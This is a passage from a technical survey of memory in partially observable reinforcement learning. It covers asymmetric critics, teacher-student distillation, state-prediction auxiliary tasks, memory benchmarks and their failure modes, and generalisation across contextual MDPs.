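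A frozen LRU can still serve as memory because it is a collection of traces that decay at many different rates, and the layers after it can learn which ones to read. Training those layers matters, since the LRU's average fell from 0.464 to 0.392 when Wang and colleagues also froze the small networks that follow each recurrent unit. They left out very easy tasks, which would have made all the memories look alike. But they also cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed on tasks that required counting or adding up evidence.

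## Training with information the deployed agent will lack

The recurrent networks and transformers described so far learn mostly from the agent's own observations and rewards. A simulator stores the true state to compute the next one, so during training a programmer can give that state at every step to any part of the program that will not be deployed. The true state is then called privileged information, and methods that use it are called asymmetric. Engineers have used such methods to train controllers for racing drones, for the plasma in a fusion reactor and, in 2026, for a robot that plays table tennis against elite players.

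### A critic that sees the state

In an actor-critic method, only the actor is deployed. The actor can therefore use the history while the critic uses the state, which is much easier to learn from than a long sequence of camera images. Pinto and colleagues (2018) trained robots this way.

A critic that sees only the state can go wrong when the policy has a memory. Suppose the T-maze's road sign stands one cell west of the start, so the agent has to make a detour to read it. In half the episodes the agent makes the detour and later turns the right way, for a reward of 4. In the other half it walks straight to the junction and guesses, for an average of 1.95. These are the values that two critics learn from one-step updates, leaving out discounting:

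| Situation | Critic given the state | Critic given history and state |
|---|---|---|
| at the start, sign not read | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| at the sign | 2.98 | 4 |
| in the corridor, sign read | 2.98 | 4 |
| in the corridor, sign not read | 2.98 | 1.95 |

The state records where the agent and the goal are, but not what the agent has read. A critic given only the state therefore assigns every place the same value, so the step towards the sign has no advantage, and with discounting the detour looks like a loss. The value from a critic also given what the agent has read rises by about 1 when the agent steps to the sign, so the actor learns to go there.

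Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove the general point. Two histories can lead to the same belief and still make the policy act differently, so their true values differ. Averaging a state value $V(s)$ over the belief gives the same number for both histories and must be wrong for at least one. Adding the history removes the error:

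$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V(h,s)\big]$$

The agent acts on its history and the environment responds according to its state, so the expected return depends on both. For a policy with memory, $V(s)$ is generally not well defined, because it depends on how likely each history is given the state, and no single probability distribution covers histories of every length. In practice, a critic trained to estimate $V(s)$ learns an average over the histories in its recent data, and that average shifts as the policy changes.

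Baisero and Amato tested the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs each. The state-only critic did well on one task, failed on four, converged to poor behaviour on two and became unstable on the last. In Heaven-Hell, the agent has to visit a priest to learn which side of a fork is heaven. Only the critic with both history and state learned this task, and it was also among the best on the others.

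It is less obvious why the state should help, since the policy gradient needs only $V(h)$. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state serves as a ready-made feature. A critic that sees only the history must first learn to extract something like a belief from it, and the true state is one sample from that belief. If they are right, any other state drawn from the belief would work equally well.

### When the state speeds up learning

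*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares error bounds for two critics. Both read the agent's memory $z$, and one also reads the state. The bounds have matching terms for limited data and limited approximation, but the bound for the critic without the state has an extra term. This term is the discounted sum of the distances between the belief given the full history and the belief given only $z$, multiplied by $2/(1-\gamma)$.

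If the memory is a window too short to include the road sign, the full history gives a certain belief at the junction, while the window gives an even split. With $\gamma = 0.98$ the multiplier is 100, so the term can be large. If the memory determines the belief, the term is zero, and the theory predicts no gain from the state. Even when the critic sees the state, the policy still has to guess at the junction if its window no longer includes the sign.

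A critic that sees the hidden state can also leave the actor with a larger error than an ordinary critic would, because the actor sees only the memory but has to fit advantages that vary with the hidden state. The analysis assumes a fixed memory rule and linear function approximation. It compares upper bounds, so it explains why the state might help but does not prove that it does in a given task.

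A critic that reads both history and state usually needs its own recurrent network. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, show that the critic can read the actor's hidden vector instead. Future actions depend on the history only through that vector, and the state provides everything else the critic needs, so replacing the history with the vector loses no relevant information. The critic's loss does not update the network that produces the vector.

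In the experiments, a simulated drone had to catch another drone within ten seconds, using a small camera image. Over 20 seeds per critic, the new critic did at least as well as the one with its own recurrent network and learned faster. The state-only critic did just as well in an open arena and only slightly worse in an arena where a wall could hide the target.

The bias was small here but severe in Heaven-Hell. One reason is that the target is usually in view. The learning algorithm probably matters too. The bias enters through the critic's value for the next state, so a state-only critic used only as a baseline for complete returns would cause none. Baisero and Amato used one-step estimates, which depend fully on that next value. Louette and colleagues used PPO with estimates that depend on it less, because they blend in real rewards over about twenty steps.

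Their critic that was given the state, the current image and the last action learned nothing useful, and this remains unexplained. They attribute it to the missing history, but the critic given only the state had even less information and learned well. The more likely cause is how the first critic trained on images.

### Copying a teacher that sees the state

Distillation first uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train a teacher that sees the state, which is comparatively easy because the teacher's task is an MDP. A student that sees only observations, such as images, then learns to imitate the teacher, so it never has to learn from reward and images at the same time. In behaviour cloning, the student trains on recordings of the teacher's episodes. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the student acts, and the teacher labels each situation with the action it would have taken.

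In the tiger problem, a teacher that sees the tiger always opens the safe door and never listens. Half of the student's training examples are therefore "open left" and half are "open right", and the observations don't distinguish the two cases. The best imitation is to open a door at random, which has an expected reward of −45. More data does not help, and neither does DAgger, because the teacher never recommends listening.

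In general, a student that imitates perfectly chooses actions with the probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s),$$

which amounts to drawing a state from the belief and doing what the teacher would do there. QMDP, the planning shortcut that averages the values of actions, at least sees that opening a door at 0.5 is terrible. The student averages the teacher's choices, and the −100 never enters its training.

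One remedy, from Warrington and colleagues (2021), is to constrain the teacher so that imitating it produces an optimal policy for an agent that cannot observe the state. In the tiger problem, such a teacher would have to listen even though it can see the tiger.

### When distillation beats learning from reward

Many robots don't have to seek out information in this way, because their cameras show nearly everything of importance. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, study this middle ground. Their condition for distillation is a small decodability error, which is the average probability that the most likely state under the belief is the wrong one:

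$$\varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_s b_t(s)\big]$$

If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, a student that imitates its teacher as well as the full history allows loses at most $2\sum_t \varepsilon_t$ compared with the teacher, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the imitation error at step $t$. With an error of 0.001 at each of 100 steps, that is 0.2. In the tiger problem the error starts at 0.5, so the bound is at least 1, the largest loss possible.

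Reinforcement learning on a stack of the last $L$ observations depends on a different condition, namely that old beliefs fade, which also justifies using short windows. The two conditions do not coincide in a simple model where the observation identifies the state with probability $1-\delta$ and can otherwise be anything.

When the state moves deterministically, each observation sharpens the belief and the transitions add no uncertainty. The student's loss is then the sum of a term of order $\delta$, which does not grow with the length of the episode, and a term of at most $2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$ for an episode of $H$ steps with $S$ states. Reinforcement learning has a similar guarantee without the first term, so the guarantee for distillation is nearly as good.

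When the environment's transitions are random, a long history may not help identify the state. In the extreme case, the environment draws a new state at every step, the agent misidentifies it with probability about $\delta$, and these errors add up over the episode. No student can then reproduce the teacher's behaviour, even with unlimited memory. The theorem is about reproducing behaviour, so it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning earns more reward. But a policy trained on reward can choose the best action given its uncertainty, while a student still copies a teacher that has no uncertainty.

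The bounds are only a qualitative guide to the experiments. With 100 states, 100 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, the term that depends on $L$ is too large to be useful at three observations, the number Song and colleagues mostly used, and falls to 0.007 only at ten.

One study trained a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid to move using images as input, with five runs per condition. Without motor noise, DAgger achieved the highest return on all three and took less computing time than reinforcement learning on the same images. Behaviour cloning performed comparably to DAgger only on the walker.

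They then added random noise to every action, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning overtook DAgger, and its lead generally grew with the noise. Adding more images to the stack sometimes improved reinforcement learning further, though training then took longer, but it did not improve DAgger. These results match the theory, but they cover only artificial noise on two bodies.

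Direct tests of the two conditions gave less clear results. A network predicting the humanoid's state from recent images had a squared error of 0.006 on an elbow angle but 0.82 on the angular velocity of an ankle, where always predicting the average would score about 1. Some of this error may come from the network and not from missing information. Song and colleagues also estimated how quickly old observations stop mattering. By that estimate the dog was the hardest of the three, yet it was the one on which reinforcement learning came closest to the optimum.

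A teacher trained on a different version of a task can produce a better student than one trained on the task itself. In an environment with noise of 0.2, students of teachers trained with more noise earned more reward than students of the teacher trained at 0.2. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Training with more noise probably makes a teacher act more alike in similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses them. The effect disappeared when the student's environment had no noise.

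Even where distillation works, seeing the state during training can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. If the last $L$ steps determine the state exactly, an agent with $A$ actions that never sees the state can need on the order of $A^L$ episodes in the worst case, which is about a million for four actions and ten steps. Cai and colleagues (2024) showed that a learner that sees the state needs only a polynomial number. Song and colleagues did not test tasks that require gathering information, where the lesson from the tiger problem still applies.

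### The state as something to predict

Privileged information can also serve as a prediction target. The actor never reads it, and reward still trains the policy, so an agent in the tiger problem can learn to listen. After one report of "left", the best prediction is a 0.85 probability that the tiger is on the left, which is also the belief. Training a memory to predict the state therefore pushes it towards the belief without anyone having to compute the belief.

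*Informed POMDP* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2023) allows for simulators that provide less than the full state. It adds training information $i$ to the POMDP, defined so that once $i$ is known, the state gives no further information about the observation. For example, $i$ can be the observation together with any extra sensor readings. The paper proves that a summary of the history is sufficient for optimal control if the agent can update it step by step and if it predicts the next reward and the next $i$ as well as the full history does.

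Their Informed Dreamer differs from DreamerV3 only in reconstructing $i$ instead of the observation. It learned faster than DreamerV3 in many environments but did worse in some. They had warned that $i$ may contain details that are irrelevant to the task and hard to predict, which can hurt learning much as noisy observations do when a model is trained to predict them.

*Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) identifies another flaw. The encoder receives only the observation, but it is trained to supply the information needed to reconstruct $i$. When the observation lacks that information, the training objective poorly approximates the intended one. Reinformed Dreamer adds a second encoder that receives $i$ during training. The model is trained so that its prediction of the next step matches this encoder's output, and the encoder used in deployment is trained to match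 that prediction.

The new agent matched or beat both DreamerV3 and Informed Dreamer in all but four environments, with five seeds per environment. It took about 20% longer to train than DreamerV3. Scaffolder, which trains two world models, took 80% to 120% longer and did better in four environments.

### Predicting a written trace of the state

*State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, by Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), trains a Transformer-XL agent called STRAT with PPO and adds an output that predicts a short text description at every step. The description gives the agent's position and heading, the goal, the current subgoal, what the agent is carrying, and whether its last action brought it closer.

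The labels need no human annotators, but all except the "closer" label need privileged information, which the agent never receives as input. The position and inventory labels come from the simulator's true state. The goal and subgoal labels come from a program that uses the task's hidden rules to work out the solution steps in advance. The "closer" label comes from the change in the critic's value estimate.

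The tasks take place on a 9×9 grid of which the agent sees 5×5 cells, with a single reward at the end. Nasir and colleagues compared STRAT with plain PPO on 60 of them, with ten seeds each:

| Task | PPO | STRAT |
|---|---|---|
| the goal object is already there | solves it | solves it |
| make the object, then reach or hold it | weaker on every task | better on every task, often by a lot |
| make the object, then put it beside another | poor | poor, but clearly better on almost half |
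| line up objects to make the goal object | fails | fails |

Nasir and colleagues removed parts of the description on two tasks to test which ones help. Predicting only the goal and subgoal was hardly better than plain PPO. Predicting only the position and the last action worked as well as the full description, and slightly better on one task. They conclude that every part is needed, but these results don't support that.

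Position is a good target for a memory because the agent cannot see it and has to work it out from its past moves. The goal is a poor target if each agent trains on a single task, as the separate learning curves suggest, because it is then always the same. Plain PPO had no privileged information, so comparing against it can't show whether writing the state out as text is better than predicting the same facts as numbers or giving them to the critic.

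## Measuring learned memory and how it fails

Nasir and colleagues' comparison left it unclear why their agent did better, and most comparisons of memory models have the same problem. Researchers usually train several agents on a task with hidden state and rank them by return. Return depends both on how well the memory recovers the hidden state and on how well the rest of the agent learns, so a ranking doesn't show which of the two made an agent better.

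In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, a recurrent agent controlling simulated robots (the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker) earned a higher return when it perceived only positions than a memoryless agent that perceived everything. The recurrent agent had less information, so its lead must have come from something else, such as a network that was easier to train. Even when a task does require memory, a good return doesn't show that training improved the memory, since Wang and colleagues found that frozen, untrained recurrent networks often do about as well as trained ones.

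### The same game with and without hidden state

Two of the same researchers helped build POPGym Arcade, a benchmark that separates these effects. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) presented it at the ICML conference in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. It has ten small video games, each in a visible and a hidden version with the same rules, image size and buttons. The visible version of BattleShip shows every earlier hit and miss, while the hidden version shows only the mark under the cursor. In the hidden version of Navigator, the agent sees the treasure and the explosives in the first frame and then only its own position. Three difficulties and two image sizes make 120 variants in total.

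Each agent used one of seven memory models, with five random seeds per model: a GRU, the LRU, a transformer, a linear transformer, MinGRU (a GRU simplified so that it trains in parallel), a gated delta network or GDN (which keeps a matrix and corrects it a little at each step), and a test-time training layer, whose memory is a set of weights that it keeps adjusting while the agent acts. The main learning algorithm was a simplified form of Q-learning without a replay buffer. Every agent had a connection that bypassed the memory, so its policy could ignore the memory in games where it was useless.

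Write $J$ for the average return, with a superscript for the agent and a subscript for the version of the game. The Memory Bias is what adding memory does to the return when nothing is hidden, and the Observability Gap is what the agent with memory loses when the state is hidden:

$$\text{Bias} = J^{\text{mem}}_{\text{visible}} - J^{\text{none}}_{\text{visible}}, \qquad \text{Gap} = J^{\text{mem}}_{\text{visible}} - J^{\text{mem}}_{\text{hidden}}$$

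The Gap's definition gives $J^{\text{mem}}_{\text{hidden}} = J^{\text{mem}}_{\text{visible}} - \text{Gap}$, and the Bias's definition gives $J^{\text{mem}}_{\text{visible}} = J^{\text{none}}_{\text{visible}} + \text{Bias}$. Together they split the number that most papers report into three parts:

$$J^{\text{mem}}_{\text{hidden}} = J^{\text{none}}_{\text{visible}} + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}$$

Averaged over all games on a common scale, GDN and MinGRU earned almost the same return in the hidden versions (0.469 and 0.471), but GDN's Gap was 0.090 smaller and its Bias was 0.091 lower. The first term is the same for both agents, so the equation gives a difference in return of $-0.091 + 0.090 = -0.001$, which matches the reported returns up to rounding. Wang and colleagues conclude that GDN is better at recovering the hidden state but does more harm to learning in other ways. The Bias was negative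 for all seven models.

I would not accept the first half of that conclusion without looking at individual games. These are raw returns in the easy Navigator:

| Memory | Visible | Hidden | Bias | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.88 | −0.20 | | 1.08 |
| LRU | 0.91 | 0.44 | +0.03 | 0.47 |
| MinGRU | 0.89 | 0.33 | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| GDN | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.80 | 0.16 |

GDN has by far the smallest Gap because it hardly learned the visible game and so had little performance to lose. In Tetris, the agents with memory scored about −0.99 in both versions, while the memoryless agent scored −0.23 on the easy setting. Tetris therefore adds nothing to any model's Gap but makes its Bias much more negative. The Gap is informative only when the agent plays the visible version well.

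The Gap can also be negative. On hard BattleShip, the LRU agent earned 0.47 with all marks visible and 0.60 with most of them hidden. Hiding marks cannot add information, so the difference must come from training. It also helps to check the memoryless agent's score in the hidden version, which the equation leaves out. On the easy setting of hidden CartPole, which shows only velocities after the first frame, MinGRU scored 0.87 and the memoryless agent scored 0.86, so MinGRU's high score is weak evidence of good memory.

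The two measures are most useful for diagnosing one agent at a time. Wang and colleagues varied the size of several memory models on BattleShip and MineSweeper, with three seeds each. Adding layers tended to worsen the Bias, and enlarging the recurrent state tended to shrink the Gap. They suggest using a smaller memory if an agent has a strongly negative Bias, and a larger one if it has a wide Gap, because it may be merging histories that it should keep apart.

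### Value smearing

In a visible game, the current frame determines the best achievable return, and earlier frames add nothing. This makes it possible to check whether an agent attends to the right things. Wang and colleagues computed how strongly the estimated values at step $n$ react to small changes in each earlier frame $o_t$, as a share of the total reaction:

$$\delta_t = \frac{\sum_a \|\nabla_{o_t} Q(z_n, a)\|_1}{\sum_{i \le n} \sum_a \|\nabla_{o_i} Q(z_n, a)\|_1}$$

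Here $z_n$ is the summary that the policy receives. These shares were averaged over many episodes and sorted by position in the episode. In a fully visible game, the whole share should fall on the last frame.

Frames from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial share in every game and for every memory model, even though the policy could bypass the memory. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. It also appeared with PPO, where it affects the policy, and with a Q-learning agent that used a replay buffer. In CartPole it persisted when they set the discount factor to 0, so that the network had to predict only the immediate reward.

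A likely cause of this smearing is that successive frames resemble one another. Along the paths that the current policy takes, a value estimate that mixes the present frame with older ones can be almost as accurate as one that uses the present frame alone, so the training loss does little to correct the mixing. This is harmless on familiar paths. The measure is also relative, so a large share for old frames doesn't by itself mean they change the value by much. Testing whether smearing matters requires changing past frames and checking whether the agent's decisions change.

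### One odd frame can disturb later decisions

Wang and colleagues recorded episodes, added noise to a single frame and ran the agent's network over the altered recording. In CartPole, noise in one frame could still change the LRU agent's preferred action 50 and 100 steps later, so drawing on many frames did not average out the bad one. They call this recurrent state contamination, and it also appeared in agents trained with PPO.

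Noise might simply confuse the image encoder, so a second test shuffled the first few frames of each episode. The encoder could handle every frame, and only the order was unusual. Later decisions still changed with the LRU in BattleShip and MineSweeper and with a transformer in CartPole.

For a linear recurrence, the arithmetic shows why this lasts. Suppose noise changes one input by $d$. The memory with the noise and the memory without it then differ by $Bd$, and $n$ steps later by

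$$\Delta h = A^n B d$$

Later observations enter both memories in the same way and cancel out of the difference, so they cannot correct the error within that layer. The error fades at the same rate as a correct memory, so a layer that can remember a road sign through a long corridor will retain a corrupted frame for just as long. An entry that keeps 99% of its value per step still holds 61% of the error after 50 steps. A GRU can in principle overwrite the error, and an ordinary frame stack drops it after $k$ steps.

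These tests measured changes in values and actions rather than lost return, so they don't show how much the disturbances matter over a whole episode. Some sensitivity to order is correct in a hidden game, because the order of events can change the hidden state. For that reason, Wang and colleagues drew their main conclusions from visible games.

All their agents learned from images, from scratch and without a world model. They suggest that a loss for predicting the next state might prevent smearing, but did not test this. Setting the discount to 0 is a poor substitute for that test, since a world model also has to predict observations. They did not test language models either. They offer smearing as one possible cause of the negative Bias and say that proving it would take further work. They also decline to rank the seven models. The LRU earned the highest return overall, but they matched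 the models by the size of the recurrent state, and matching by parameters or training time could have changed the order.

### Replacing information that is out of date

Contamination is a failure to discard information that should not affect later decisions. A related problem arises when correct information becomes outdated. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, published at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2026, tests this with the Endless T-Maze. The agent walks through several corridors in one episode, each with a new sign, and succeeds only if every turn is correct. The corridors either all have the same length (fixed) or have random lengths up to a maximum (uniform).

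The table shows success rates for a maximum length of ten, each averaged over ten training runs with 100 test episodes per run. SHM is Stable Hadamard Memory, a matrix memory that learns which of its entries to strengthen or weaken. FFM is fast and forgetful memory, the set of decaying traces.

| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
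| 3, fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 10, fixed | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1, uniform | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 3, uniform | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 10, uniform | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The LSTM scored 1.00 in 13 of the 16 configurations, and its lowest score was 0.69. FFM handled corridors of fixed length, but its performance dropped sharply when the lengths varied.

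Decaying traces could plausibly explain the collapse. Suppose each sign has its own entry in a trace with forgetting factor $\lambda$, and the agent follows whichever entry is larger. The newest sign must then outweigh all the older ones combined. If every corridor has ten steps, this holds whenever $\lambda^{10}$ is below one half, so $\lambda = 0.9$ works. If some corridors have only one step, $\lambda$ must be below one half, and after a ten-step corridor the newest sign has faded to less than a thousandth of its original weight. FFM has many traces with different factors, and later layers can combine them, but those layers must learn a much harder function than when all corridors have the same length.

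The study attributes the LSTM's success to its learned forget gate. A separate comparison of a plain recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM supports this. The plain network passed only a few of the tests that changed the number or length of corridors after training. The GRU passed more, and the LSTM did better still at new lengths.

The ranking of LSTM against the other families is much weaker evidence. GTrXL scored near chance even with a single corridor, where there is nothing to rewrite, although Ni and colleagues had trained transformers to remember a sign for 1,500 steps. Its failures with more corridors therefore don't show whether it can rewrite its memory. The researchers tuned each agent separately, but the agents ran in three different software frameworks with very different settings. I calculate from the listed settings that the LSTM agent received about 39,000 gradient updates during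 its 2 million steps, GTrXL about 2,900, and FFM and SHM about 1,500 each. The LSTM's learning rate also started six times as high as the one for FFM and SHM. More updates might have changed the ranking.

A success rate for whole episodes can also hide partial ability. With three or five corridors, SHM and GTrXL typically got through all but one.

The study's other task, Color-Cubes, takes place on a small grid where coloured cubes occasionally teleport. The agent has to fetch a cube of a given colour, but it sees the cubes' colours only at certain moments. In the two versions with several cubes, every agent scored 0.00. These identical scores don't show which memory model is better, and without a run in which the colours stay visible, it isn't clear that memory caused the failures.

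### Keeping, replacing and transforming

In October 2026, the same group went further with *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), which classifies what an observation requires of memory by its effect on the correct answer. If the answer stays the same, the agent has to retain it. If the new answer doesn't depend on the old one, the agent has to rewrite it. Otherwise the agent has to transform it, as when a "rune" in the corridor reverses the meaning of the sign. The paper calls this experience fusion.

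The number of possible answers determines how much memory a task needs. If $K$ answers are equally likely and the agent's memory at a maze junction can take $M$ values, the chance of a correct turn is at most $M/K$, because each memory value can lead to only one answer. A memoryless agent in a T-maze has $M = 1$ and $K = 2$, so its chance is at most one half.

An agent needs only one bit of memory (two states) if all the runes are reversing runes, because it can flip its stored answer. If another rune restores the original sign, the agent must remember that sign as well as its current answer, which takes four states. The most complicated of the five rune combinations needs ten states. FFM, SHM and GTrXL had their lowest success rates on combinations that need at least four states.

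Their agent, ALER, adds ten memory slots to an LSTM. At each step it can overwrite mainly one slot and leave the rest nearly unchanged, and a learned gate mixes what it reads from the slots with the LSTM's own state. ALER reached at least 0.82 in all 16 Endless T-Maze configurations and at least 0.99 on all five rune combinations. The gain on the Endless T-Maze is small because a plain LSTM had already done well there. The image version of the rune mazes provides stronger evidence for the slots. There, ALER had a higher average in eight of ten configurations than an LSTM agent with the same image encoder, LSTM size and PPO settings.

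### What four other benchmarks add

POPGym, from 2023, made it possible to compare many memory models with little compute, using small tasks such as card games and pole balancing. According to Wang and colleagues' work on frozen networks, POPGym's own comparison ranked the GRU first, although S5 later did better on its tasks. The noisy versions of CartPole and Pendulum are poor tests of memory because agents that use only the current observation do well on them. POPGym also has fully observable versions of its tasks, but their observations have a different format, so an agent needs a different input layer for each version.

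Memory Gym, which includes Mortar Mayhem and Searing Spotlights, has visible and hidden versions in the same format. Pleines and colleagues used these to trace an apparent memory failure to advantage normalisation. Memory Gym's later, endless tasks require the agent to remember a growing sequence, so they measure how much it can remember before it fails. The Endless T-Maze, by contrast, never requires more than one bit of memory, however many corridors it has.

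POBAX, the 2025 suite with the ten-step T-maze, selects tasks by memory improvability. A task qualifies if an agent with more information about the state does clearly better than one with less, other things being roughly equal. The informed agent then provides a ceiling and the memoryless agent a floor. In Battleship, an agent that sees a list of all its past shots is a fairer ceiling than one that sees the enemy's ships, since no memory could reveal the ships. Memory improvability is a test of the task, whereas the Observability Gap measures one agent.

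Its creators list eight kinds of partial observability, including noise, blocked views, uncertainty about one's own position and opponents with unknown intentions. They leave such opponents to multi-agent benchmarks. Raising the number of parallel environments from 64 to 256 generally improved results in a maze, and wider networks helped on a Walker task where the agent observes only velocities. The creators therefore fix these general settings for each task and tune only the algorithm-specific ones. With 30 seeds per agent, a recurrent agent, a variant designed for hidden state and a transformer all finished between the floor and the ceiling.

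*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) presents MIKASA and sorts memory tasks by whether the agent must remember objects, places, an order of events or many things at once. It collects existing tasks under a common interface and adds 32 new ones for a simulated robot arm. A memoryless agent with access to the full state could solve all 32, so the movements themselves can be learned.

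In one of the new tasks, a coloured cube appears and then disappears, and the arm must pick the cube of the same colour from several. With three colours and frequent rewards, an LSTM agent did better than a memoryless one. With five or nine colours, both scored nearly zero. When the reward came only at the end, both failed even with three colours.

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested large pretrained robot models that take images and instructions, and the results show how an agent can pass a memory test without much memory. In three-colour trials, where guessing would succeed 33% of the time, one of these models, OpenVLA, succeeded 21% of the time when it committed to four actions at a time and 59% when it committed to eight. The researchers think a longer run of actions lets the arm act on the cue before the model loses it. With nine colours the advantage vanished, and the success rates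 were 8% and 6%. MIKASA doesn't cover the overwriting of old information.

### Exploration bonuses change the ranking

An agent can only remember what it has come across, so how it explores also affects its score. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained six kinds of agent with PPO, with and without exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for encountering something new. E3B, the bonus in the table below, is larger the less an observation resembles earlier ones in the same episode.

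The experiments used three tasks. In Mystery Path, from Memory Gym, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and a step off the path sends it back to the start. In MiniGrid Memory, it has to look for an object and later choose the matching one at a junction. In a task adapted from POPGym, it sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order. RetNet (a relative of linear attention) and Mamba-2 (a state-space model) both train in parallel. Each table cell shows the success rate without and with the bonus, averaged over ten seeds.

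| Memory | Mystery Path | MiniGrid Memory | Reverse recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| RetNet | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.91 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| GDN | 0.17 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 → 0.34 | 0.86 → 0.76 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| none | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.35 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

On MiniGrid Memory, Mamba-2 is the best of the five memory models without the exploration bonus, and the LSTM is at chance. When the bonus is added, the LSTM becomes the best and Mamba-2 the worst. On Mystery Path, the five look about equal without the bonus but differ with it. The bonus makes no real difference on reverse recall, because the symbols appear on a fixed schedule and there is nothing to explore.

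Malegaonkar and colleagues explain the first two results by what the agent must remember after exploring. In MiniGrid Memory that is a single bit, which any of these networks can hold once the bonus has taught the agent to look for the object. In Mystery Path it is a whole path, and the bonus helps only networks that can learn to store it. Their explanation relies on differences in "capacity", but the GRU and LSTM did worst of the five on the path and best on the list of ten symbols, so capacity in this sense depends on the task.

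The results also depended on the reward. A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path in Mystery Path did not change the best policy, yet every agent without a bonus ended with a success rate of 0.00, because agents could avoid the penalty by staying on cells they knew were safe. Rewarding each step forward along the path instead raised RetNet to 0.75 without any bonus, and adding E3B lowered it to 0.61. All agents used the same training settings, which avoids the uneven tuning of the rewriting study but may suit some networks better than others.

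### Which comparisons to trust

The most reliable comparisons change one thing about one agent, such as whether it sees the full state, whether it gets a bonus, or whether its opening frames are shuffled, because this keeps most confounding factors fixed. Comparisons between architectures are reliable when the agents share their software, amount of training and tuning effort, as the LSTM and ALER did in the rune mazes with images. Even then, the result holds only for that task and reward. The POPGym ranking, the rewriting ranking and the table above put different models first, and I see no basis for a general order.

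Successes are also stronger evidence than failures. The LSTM's perfect score on ten random corridors shows that an LSTM trained with PPO can learn to replace old information. GTrXL's failure shows only that one training set-up did not work, and several earlier failures of recurrent agents disappeared after a change to the learning rate or a normalisation step.

For a new task, a designer would learn more from four runs than from any published ranking. The runs test an agent with memory and one without, each on a version of the task where everything is visible and a version where some information is hidden. If the two agents score the same on the hidden version, the memory isn't helping. If the agent with memory does badly even when nothing is hidden, the problem lies in training, and a larger memory may make it worse.

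## Why policies fail in environments they have not met

Most of the scores so far come from agents tested in the environments they trained in. A robot or a network defender usually has to work in a different environment, where agents often do much worse. Part of the reason is again hidden information, because an agent in a new environment does not know which one it is in.

### Contextual MDPs and the generalisation gap

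A contextual MDP is a family of environments that share a structure. Hallak and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. Each state has two parts, $s = (c, s')$. Every episode begins with a random draw of the context $c$, which then stays fixed while $s'$ changes from step to step. The context can affect the rewards, the transitions, the observations or the starting state. In the T-maze, the side of the goal is a context with two values, and the context could also include the corridor's length.

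The agent trains on a limited set of contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and then has to act in others without further training. Its generalisation gap is

$$\frac{1}{|C_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{train}}} J_c(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[J_c(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. In the milder kind of test, $p_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution that also produced the training contexts. A harder kind uses a different distribution, so that the agent may meet contexts outside the range it trained on. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) combines this with partial observability: the context sets physical properties such as gravity and friction, the agent never sees it, and the policy has to act on the history.

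A small gap is not good in itself, since an agent that fails everywhere has no gap at all.

### How many mazes an agent needs

Researchers used to train and test game-playing agents on the same levels, which cannot reveal a gap. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, generated levels from random seeds instead, so that they could train on a chosen number of levels and test on new ones from the same generator. One of their environments, RandomMazes, is partially observable. The agent looks for a goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, sees only the 9×9 cells around it, and remembers with an LSTM. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the scores (out of 100) are averages over three seeds:

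| Training mazes | Score in training mazes | Score in new mazes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 15 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 12 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 6 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 1 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0 |

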